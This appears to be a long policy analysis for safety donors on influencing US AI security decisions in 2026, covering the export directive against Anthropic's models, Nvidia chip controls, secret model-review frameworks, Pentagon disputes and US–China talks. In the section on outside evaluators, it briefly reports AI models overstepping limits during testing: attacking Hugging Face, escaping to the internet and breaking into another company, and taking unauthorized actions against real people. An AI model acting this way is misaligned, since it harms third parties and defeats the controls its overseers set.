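In return, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a Reuters account carried by DW. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further promises, including earlier government access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time,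 though it interrupts harmless coding work more often.

After the letter, refusing voluntary early access under Executive Order 14409 looked much riskier. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to use if they did not follow the order's process.

### How Amazon's findings reached the cabinet

Anthropic confirms that the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Herrera and Nolan, who spoke to two people familiar with Amazon, give the fullest account of how officials learned of it. Jassy mentioned his researchers' findings during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials urged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said other developers' models worried him too.

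The Wall Street Journal also reported that Jassy had told Bessent, so the conversation is well supported. The claim that the subject came up by chance is less certain, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and people close to Amazon had reason to play down its part in shutting down Anthropic's best products. A Politico source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called officials before the shutdown.

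Jassy's call may have mattered less than these accounts suggest. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, and would not say whether Jassy had raised concerns. The National Security Agency had wanted controls before Jassy spoke to anyone. His warning may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose a restriction that some already wanted. It probably still affected the timing, because the government had let the launch go ahead three days earlier.

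None of these accounts mentions a political gift. Amazon had a technical finding, and its chief executive was already in regular contact with the White House. An independent safety group could have made the same finding by paying for a few researchers and access to the model, but getting it to the Treasury secretary within a day would have been much harder.

### Who could be heard in those 18 days

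Anthropic had better access to officials than almost any outside group could get. Amodei had met Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles in April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Those relationships did not prevent the letter, but they probably helped Anthropic begin negotiating within hours of receiving it. Its engineers could also offer a fix for the jailbreak and early access to future models, both of which officials wanted.

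Everyone else had less to offer. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government had overreacted to the report. Her assessment was useful evidence, but she could make it only because Anthropic had shown her the report.

On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the restriction and the name of whoever would decide. The members requested a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls. No public evidence connects the letter to his decision, and Anthropic and the department were already negotiating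 a deal when the letter went out.

On June 23 an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew it seven days later. The suit may have added some pressure, since a ruling against the department could have limited its use of such letters, but it was a slower remedy than Anthropic's own talks.

An outside group that started spending on June 13 would probably have achieved little. It could have paid for advertisements, polls or lobbyists, but the negotiators were arguing over how dangerous one jailbreak was, and most outsiders hadn't seen the report. An established technical group would have had a better chance. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same flaws, but it had an obvious interest in that result, so an independent check would have mattered. A laboratory that officials already trusted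 might have been able to do one within days if it had access to those models and the report.

The two sides also had no agreed scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one only after the directive. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could find it. A safety donor could have funded such a scale a year earlier. Officials might have ignored it, but they would at least have had a standard that didn't come from the companies they were dealing with.

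Safety donors might also disagree about which result to seek. Some would have wanted the models to stay offline, while others would have objected to a secret restriction on one company, even if they supported the government's power to block dangerous models. The final agreement gave the government more testing and reporting, which many safety groups favor, though there is no public account of any of them taking part in the talks.

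### Nvidia and the chip controls

Nvidia's long dispute over chip sales to China began on April 9, 2025, when the government told the company that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. A few days before, chief executive Jensen Huang had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that reportedly cost $1 million a head. NPR had just reported that the White House had dropped the planned restriction after the dinner, but any promise Huang may have won there lasted less than a week.

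Huang then had months to try to persuade the president, unlike most outsiders in the Anthropic case. He met Trump repeatedly and argued that Chinese developers should remain dependent on American technology. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same argument inside the White House.

| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Lost sales and a $4.5 billion charge |
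| July 2025 | Government promises H20 licenses | Restriction reversed after about three months |
| August 2025 | Licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Permission to sell, at a price |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share | Access for a better chip, but not for Nvidia's best |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill | No duty to serve American buyers first |
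| November 2026 | License rule for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | Possible loss of sales to those data centers |

Nvidia earned little in China from the concessions it won from Trump. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Trump was also willing to put an explicit price on a license, as the revenue shares show. The payments would go to the government, not to a campaign, and only a company with sales could offer them.

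Opponents had time to organize as well. In July 2025, twenty security experts and former officials wrote to Lutnick objecting to the H20 sales, but the department issued licenses anyway. The opponents got further in Congress, where the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defense bill in October. The measure would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of these chips, reportedly supported it, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in early December, and negotiators left the measure out of the final bill that week.

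It's unclear how much Nvidia's lobbying contributed to that result. White House opposition might have been enough on its own, although Nvidia had spent months encouraging it. Advocates used the time to turn an objection into text that the Senate passed, which nobody could have done in the 18 days of the Anthropic dispute. Chip controls came up again in the next defense bill. In early December 2026, lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before advancing stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun.

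The November 2026 rule went against Nvidia's commercial interests despite Huang's access to Trump. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Suppliers now need licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the rule applies to the chips, the department can restrict remote use without showing that every remote session is an export. The House had passed a bill on remote access ten months earlier, so companies had ample warning that the government might act.

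The restriction on Nvidia's H20 lasted about three months, while Anthropic got its models back in 18 days. Anthropic could satisfy officials with a technical fix and better cooperation, but no change to the H20 would have settled the argument over whether China should have it. The longer dispute mainly helped people outside the negotiations by giving them time to publish objections and find supporters in Congress.

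### Gifts and tariff exemptions

No dataset of AI export letters is large enough to test whether political spending affects them. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on a similar decision. It studies the tariffs that Trump imposed on Chinese goods from 2018, when importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt individual products. In principle, an application was more likely to succeed if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, no substitute was available outside China, and the product was not strategically important to China. The Trade Representative's office decided alone, without a vote in Congress.

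Importers filed 52,747 applications. Fotak and colleagues analyzed 7,015 from publicly traded companies. The office approved 14.6 percent of these. They estimated how the chance of approval varied with a company's lobbying and with its political action committee's contributions in the 2016 election cycle. They scaled both by the company's assets and controlled for its size, finances, industry and type of product, as well as measures of the official criteria.

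The table gives the change in the chance of approval for a one-standard-deviation increase in spending. The dollar amounts are the size of that increase for a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which is typical of the sample.

| Spending in the 2016 cycle | Amount | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Republicans | About $44,000 | +3.94 percentage points |
| Gifts to Democrats | About $13,000 | −3.40 percentage points |
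| Lobbying | About $75,000 | +2.15 percentage points |

Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded companies that had supported the president's party and punished those that had supported the opposition. They estimate that political spending added a net 94 approvals to the total of 1,022. Companies had better odds of approval if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration or later did, but not if they gave to Trump's inauguration. The link between inaugural gifts and results was also weak in the dispute over the May draft order.

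The dollar figures make it hard to believe that gifts caused the whole difference in approval rates. Judging by share prices, an approval was worth about $51 million to a typical company, so raising the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points was worth about $2 million per application. If $44,000 in gifts bought that, companies should have given far more. Fotak and colleagues suggest that the risk of backing the losing party held them back. The gifts may also partly reflect something else, such as an older relationship with Republican officials, which a new donor could not get by giving the same amount.

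The gifts came at least two years before the tariffs, so companies did not make them to win exemptions. But companies that favor Republicans may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The results for gifts remained when the researchers accounted for differences between states and industries and for each company's number of employees. The lobbying result was weaker and was no longer statistically significant in several of those tests. The study covers one administration and omits super PACs.

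The paper says the office almost never approved goods on a list of China's industrial priorities, yet in its summary data 62 percent of approved applications were for such goods, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The 3.94-point estimate comes from a model that uses list membership as a variable. In a simpler model without that variable, Republican gifts also helped and Democratic gifts hurt, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

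Fotak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the Commerce Department's exemptions from steel and aluminum tariffs. Among 14,671 requests, they found no relationship between political spending and approval. The department posted requests publicly and invited comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. The researchers attribute the result to this openness. The department's approval rate of almost 89 percent may also explain it, since it left less for political influence to change.

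The June 2026 letter came from the same department but had none of that openness. The tariff evidence suggests that this might leave more room for favoritism. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, and on June 26 another developer limited the release of its new models at the government's request. That makes pure retaliation less likely, but hostility toward Anthropic could still have made officials quicker to impose such a drastic restriction.

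A donor can infer little about an urgent security decision from the size of the tariff effects. The trade office processed thousands of similar requests over many months, so a small bias could show up in the average. The Commerce Department made one decision about Anthropic in about a day, with no application for a friendly official to favor. Fear of a cyberattack could easily have outweighed any memory of past gifts.

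A safety donor also has no product to exempt. As with the executives' meetings at the Obama White House, a favor to one company is a much smaller request than a testing standard for all developers. The donor might do better to push for a process like the one the Commerce Department used for steel, with published criteria and independent oversight. Officials could publish the criteria for lifting a restriction while keeping sensitive evidence secret. The four House members asked Lutnick for those criteria, among other things, in June.

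## Reaching defense agencies and classified processes

The four House members who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June 2026 knew which decision they were questioning and which department had made it. Outsiders often know much less about a classified process, because officials can keep the question, the evidence and the timetable secret. A donor who pays for a careful study of AI and cyberattacks may never learn whether officials already had better evidence or had made up their minds a month earlier. The donor also gets no feedback to help with the next attempt.

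### Who can take part

Access to classified material requires both a security clearance and a need to know. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, because a federal agency or a contractor with classified work must sponsor the application. Applicants normally have to be US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. A top-secret clearance commonly takes more than six months.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
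|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Design tests, run them and draft recommendations | Superiors can overrule them, and they can't discuss the work outside |
| Contractors | Supply models and computing, and advise on what is feasible | They see only what their contract requires, and they want the next contract |
| Cleared advisers | Review evidence and criticize plans | The agency chooses the advisers and usually the questions |
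| Some members of Congress | Question officials in closed sessions, and fund or restrict programs | They rely on agencies for information and can't publish what they learn |

Members of Congress don't go through a clearance investigation, but agencies brief mainly the intelligence and armed services committees. On November 20, 2026, Trump issued an executive order that makes it harder for Congress to learn about these processes from companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also summarizes this order, which requires all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. Democrats take over the committees in January, but an AI developer with a Pentagon contract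 can't answer the committees' questions without notifying the White House.

### How officials decide which models to cover

Section 3(a) of Order 14409 set out how officials would identify covered frontier models. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) on behalf of the Pentagon, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They had 60 days to complete these steps:

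1. Develop classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores, to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. Set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
3. Leave "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

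In the third step, "determination" could mean either the threshold itself or the decision that a particular model has crossed it. Under either reading, the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, which had to be consulted only about the design of the process.

The technical choices in the first step can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, the threshold is 60, and a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task per attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model scores about 30 and the order does not cover it. If they allow five independent attempts and count any success, its chance of solving each task rises to 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 percent, and it scores about 83, well over the threshold. An agency employee who chooses the number of attempts could therefore decide whether a developer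 faces a review, and no outsider would know that the employee had made a choice.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. A developer can ask the government about a particular model. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so outside researchers might see some assessments but have no right to them. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, nobody could sue under it merely because the NSA director skipped a required consultation.

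### What is known about the unpublished framework

An official said the order's voluntary framework for early access was complete by the August 1 deadline, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House decided to share the framework only with selected companies, at the meetings on August 4, which left researchers and allied governments guessing how the policy worked (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

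Most public knowledge of the contents comes from people who were briefed that day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Several officials from different agencies take part in the review. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees" have limited access to them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts how companies use unreleased models internally. Many safety researchers have wanted such a restriction for years, but they can't check whether this one is real.

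The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The published order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so officials settled one of the most disputed questions in AI policy between June and August, without releasing a draft. Developers of open models avoid a review, but Nolan's sources fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The framework also leaves out most of the best Chinese models, which worry Washington most, because they are open.

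Officials began controlling releases before they finished writing the rules. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Twelve days later, the administration cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that such requests amount to licensing because the Commerce Department had just forced two Anthropic models offline. The center is a liberal think tank and a persistent critic of Trump. OpenAI agreed to the delay, though the Anthropic case had made refusal look risky.

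Public pressure has not visibly made the process more open. A group of Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked in a letter for the framework to be published. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear which companies are taking part. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the participating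 companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

These letters cost little, and the campaign may still succeed with a new Congress. But in the campaign's first weeks, even a broad coalition could not get the White House to release a document that the competing companies had already seen.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

Outsiders could take part in testing more easily before the NSA took the lead. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and remains industry's main government contact for testing.

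CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Some tests take place in classified settings, with evaluators from an interagency group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense and Energy departments and the NSA among the group's members. CAISI is a civilian center and can evidently handle secret work, so secrecy alone does not explain why the order put the NSA in charge.

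The center lost influence quickly in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In early May the center announced expanded testing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sign of new interest in safety, but later that month the department deleted a web page about the center's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

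Those reports were among the few government assessments that people without clearances could read. On June 30, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the national cyber director and the science adviser about the pause, asking them to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Lawmakers could also give the center a firmer legal basis. A June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would do this by requiring the Commerce Department to set up a similar center within 60 days of enactment.

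The center still kept working with outsiders. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another under which the center helps evaluate AI that federal agencies want to buy. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Leicht sees the center's recovery as evidence that officials return to competent testers even when security alarms them. That may be true, but the center depends on officials who replaced its director within a week.

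### The June memorandum

Order 14409 covers developers' releases, while the national security memorandum Trump signed three days later covers what the military and intelligence agencies buy and use. Besides the contract terms and the classified annex, the memorandum sets deadlines that a well-informed outsider could have planned around. Agencies had until early October to bring in models from several suppliers faster and submit standard methods for testing them. The Pentagon had until early September to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, which it must now review every year.

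Publishing the memorandum therefore gave outsiders a timetable, but not the drafts. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable. Safety researchers share these goals, and a laboratory with relevant results would have something to offer the officials responsible for them.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees it as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it can't build. Companies that cooperate get contracts and shared security work, and those that don't face the threat of termination. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the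 administration admits, and doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply the memorandum's accountability language. Officials report exceptions to the termination rule to two White House advisers, so outsiders may never learn which companies got one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum's contract terms followed a dispute over two limits in Anthropic's contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes." They disagreed partly about who should decide which uses are acceptable. Officials regard that as a matter for the law and the chain of command.

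When the talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier whose products might endanger government systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted, according to the Center for American Progress. Competition weakened Anthropic's position because the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms without giving up advanced AI.

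Officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that in April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations. Having the better product let Anthropic keep a relationship with one defense agency but did not get the designation lifted.

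Anthropic challenged two government designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

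The August victory shows that a court can find a security decision unlawful. A company can prove retaliation partly from what officials said in public, which is easier than showing that a secret risk assessment was wrong. But the Pentagon had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to overturn both to remove the label. About seven months passed between the breakdown of the talks and the appeals ruling, long enough for the best models' time horizon to roughly quadruple at METR's latest rate.

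Even a complete victory in court might not restore the contract Anthropic wanted. A court can cancel a designation, but it would not normally order the Pentagon to buy a product on the seller's terms. The June memorandum also now directs agencies to demand control over the systems they use. Outside groups have even less to gain from litigation, because they usually can't show that a designation harmed them directly, though they can file supporting briefs at modest cost. Groups that want to ban particular military uses of AI would do better to seek a clause in the annual defense bill, as Nguyen proposes for surveillance.

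Anthropic lost despite its money, its lawyers and a model that the government was using, so a donor can't count on a safety-minded developer to protect the donor's interests in defense negotiations. A developer's bargaining power depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace it, and the memorandum directs agencies to keep several suppliers for that reason.

### Defense appointees and share prices

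Companies can also gain influence when their people take government jobs. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, 2014) tests whether investors value such appointments. It uses the announcements of all Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointees across six administrations and measures abnormal returns for the listed companies to which appointees had ties. Brown and Huang used the same measure for White House meetings.

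Shares in the connected companies rose more than expected when presidents announced the appointments. The gains were larger for top jobs and for appointments investors had not anticipated. Luechinger and Moser found no effect when they ran the same test on the companies' close competitors and on other dates. Investors seem to have expected benefits for the appointee's former company, since competitors' shares should also have risen if investors thought a capable appointee would help the whole defense industry. Share prices also rose when companies hired former defense officials.

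The study measures investors' expectations rather than appointees' decisions. An appointee may favor a former employer, but may also understand its products better or share its view of what the military needs. The results are stronger evidence that personal ties matter in defense decisions than that a donor could profit from those ties. A president chooses the appointees, and donors who want to hire experienced people must compete with contractors that can earn back a high salary through a single sale.

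Collin Burns's removal shows that a tie to a company can also be a liability. Investors in the study valued ties to companies that presidents had chosen people from, but Burns had a tie to a company the administration was fighting.

### Security and the advantage of incumbents

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. If they published the tasks, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop measuring real ability. The tasks might also reveal unfixed software flaws, and attackers would learn from the results which model was most worth stealing. A developer who knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

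None of these reasons requires officials to hide how long a review lasts, who conducts it, which broad kinds of model it covers or how a company can contest a result. Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking process and leaves open whether to publish the framework, so keeping the framework secret was the White House's choice. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on faith in institutions alone.

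The charge that secrecy favors incumbents is plausible. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were largely absent from the August previews. Campus Technology notes that large developers already have security teams, government contacts and equipment for giving officials controlled access. They can also raise commercial interests in the same conversations. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies pitched ideas that week to keep federal contracts flowing, while lawmakers complained that the administration's approach was ad hoc.

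But the companies included in the talks also bear most of the burden. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would then avoid a 30-day delay. Anthropic, a leading incumbent, suffered more from security decisions in 2026 than any small developer did. Secrecy therefore seems to favor companies that officials currently trust, whatever their size. This is worse for a safety donor than an advantage for large companies would be, because officials can change their minds about whom to trust without explaining why.

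Publishing the framework while keeping the tests secret would answer most of the complaints from both sides. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the process arbitrary and burdensome, while Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a secret rulebook can't protect the public. They want different rules but could both campaign for disclosure, and a donor could support that campaign without deciding how strict the rules should be.

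### What a donor can fund

**Outside evaluators.** A donor without defense contacts probably has the best chance of influence by funding organizations outside the government that test models. These organizations need no clearance to study a released model, and they can publish methods that officials may later use inside a classified process. Leicht argues that good outside evaluators weaken the intelligence agencies' claim to be the only ones with the necessary expertise. For example, METR and Redwood Research got the job of examining what went wrong when an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

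Evaluators, who depend on developers for access to unreleased models, can make serious mistakes. Nolan reports that a Meta model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its own cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Donors who fund evaluators should therefore pay for secure facilities as well as researchers. A single public failure could persuade officials to keep all advanced testing inside the NSA, even if the NSA would have made the same mistake.

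**Staff placements.** Training technically skilled people for government jobs can place someone among the officials who design the tests. Federal law generally bars outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's government salary, but universities and nonprofits can lend staff to agencies under formal exchange programs, and donors can fund fellowships. Donors may not direct a fellow's official work or receive classified information from it.

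Suppose, again with invented figures, that a donor trains ten people, half of them get cleared jobs, and one in five of those ends up working on model tests. On average, that puts one person in a position to influence the tests. If that person raises the chance of a better test by four percentage points, the program's reach is about four points. The main difficulty is timing. A program that started when Trump signed Order 14409 would have had no reach over the initial tests, because the agencies had 60 days to design them and a top-secret clearance takes about three times as long.

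Placements can also provoke a backlash. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk, had helped pay for fellows in congressional offices and agencies. Critics saw a wealthy donor trying to shape policy from inside government. After Burns, a placement program with close ties to one developer looks especially fragile. A program that backed many candidates with varied political and professional backgrounds would be more likely to survive a change in the administration's preferences, though the donor would have less say over what they recommend.

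**Experts who can get clearances.** Some specialists could advise the government without taking permanent jobs. The June memorandum directs officials to start creating a reserve of outside AI experts to help with security problems as needed. Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve will work, and asks whether companies will feel obliged to take part. If they do, most volunteers could come from contractors. A donor could pay for independent academics to spend time on this work if the agency allowed it and the academics disclosed who was paying them. The donor would have to accept that the academics might never be able to say what they had done.

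**Whistleblower protection.** Cleared employees may know about a dangerous shortcut that no outside evaluator can see. Telling the press could be a crime, but they can report classified concerns to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. Donors can fund lawyers with clearances to guide them, and can support stronger protection for employees of AI developers. Leicht considers this more important as developers and defense agencies work more closely together. It will probably help few people, but a committee can learn from one credible report exactly what to ask, which it otherwise couldn't know because of secrecy.

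## Reaching negotiations between states

Negotiations between states are nearly as private as classified processes, but they follow a public calendar. Advocates often know months ahead when the US and Chinese presidents will meet, even though they will never see the draft of a US–China statement. Whether lobbyists can use that notice depends largely on the form of the commitment, because the form determines whose consent the US president needs.

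### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties requires 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. Lobbyists know how to influence that kind of vote, but the rule favors opponents, who need only 34 senators to block a treaty. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, even 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to approve one.

Executive agreements don't need that vote, but they also bind the United States under international law. They have made up more than nine in ten US international agreements since the Second World War. If an agreement needs a new statute, advocates can lobby both houses as they would on any bill. Otherwise they have to persuade the executive branch.

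Leaders can sign a political declaration, read it out or describe it in separate press releases. It creates no legal duty, so they can drop it later without breaking international law. It may still matter, because officials receive instructions to carry it out and other governments notice when they don't.

Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the executive may commit the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way only by treaty or with authority from a statute, so Congress has a role in such agreements. A binding limit on military AI could fall under that rule. A president who expects trouble in Congress therefore has another reason to prefer a nonbinding declaration, which the rule would not cover.

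AI diplomacy has relied almost entirely on declarations, from Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to the US–China announcements of 2026. The main American exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but signing alone did not oblige the United States to carry it out.

Conventional lobbying has little influence over declarations because legislators don't vote on them. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of executive agreements and the more important nonbinding ones, but only after officials have concluded them. This requirement does not cover nonbinding documents made under defense or intelligence authorities. Once Congress receives a text, it can hold hearings or refuse to fund the follow-up work, so a donor with allies on the relevant committees still has some influence over what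 happens next.

### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that National Security Council and State Department officials led the American side and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel did not continue after Biden left office.

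Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model revived U.S.-China discussions of AI and led officials to discuss an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed during the visit to start an official dialogue. The White House's first list for the trip had 16 business leaders on it, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, boarded the president's plane in Alaska, according to Fudan University.

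Trade officials then took charge. Treasury Secretary Bessent led for the United States, and the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described the first dialogue as part of the trade consultations of September 2026. China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026) lists Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the heads of the delegations. A donor who had spent years building contacts among arms-control specialists at the State Department would have known people who were not leading the talks.

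At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which is almost identical but uses the ordinary term, artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

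Progress since then has been modest. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

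Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In speeches at the regional summit there, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, but he described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first description but probably not the second. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

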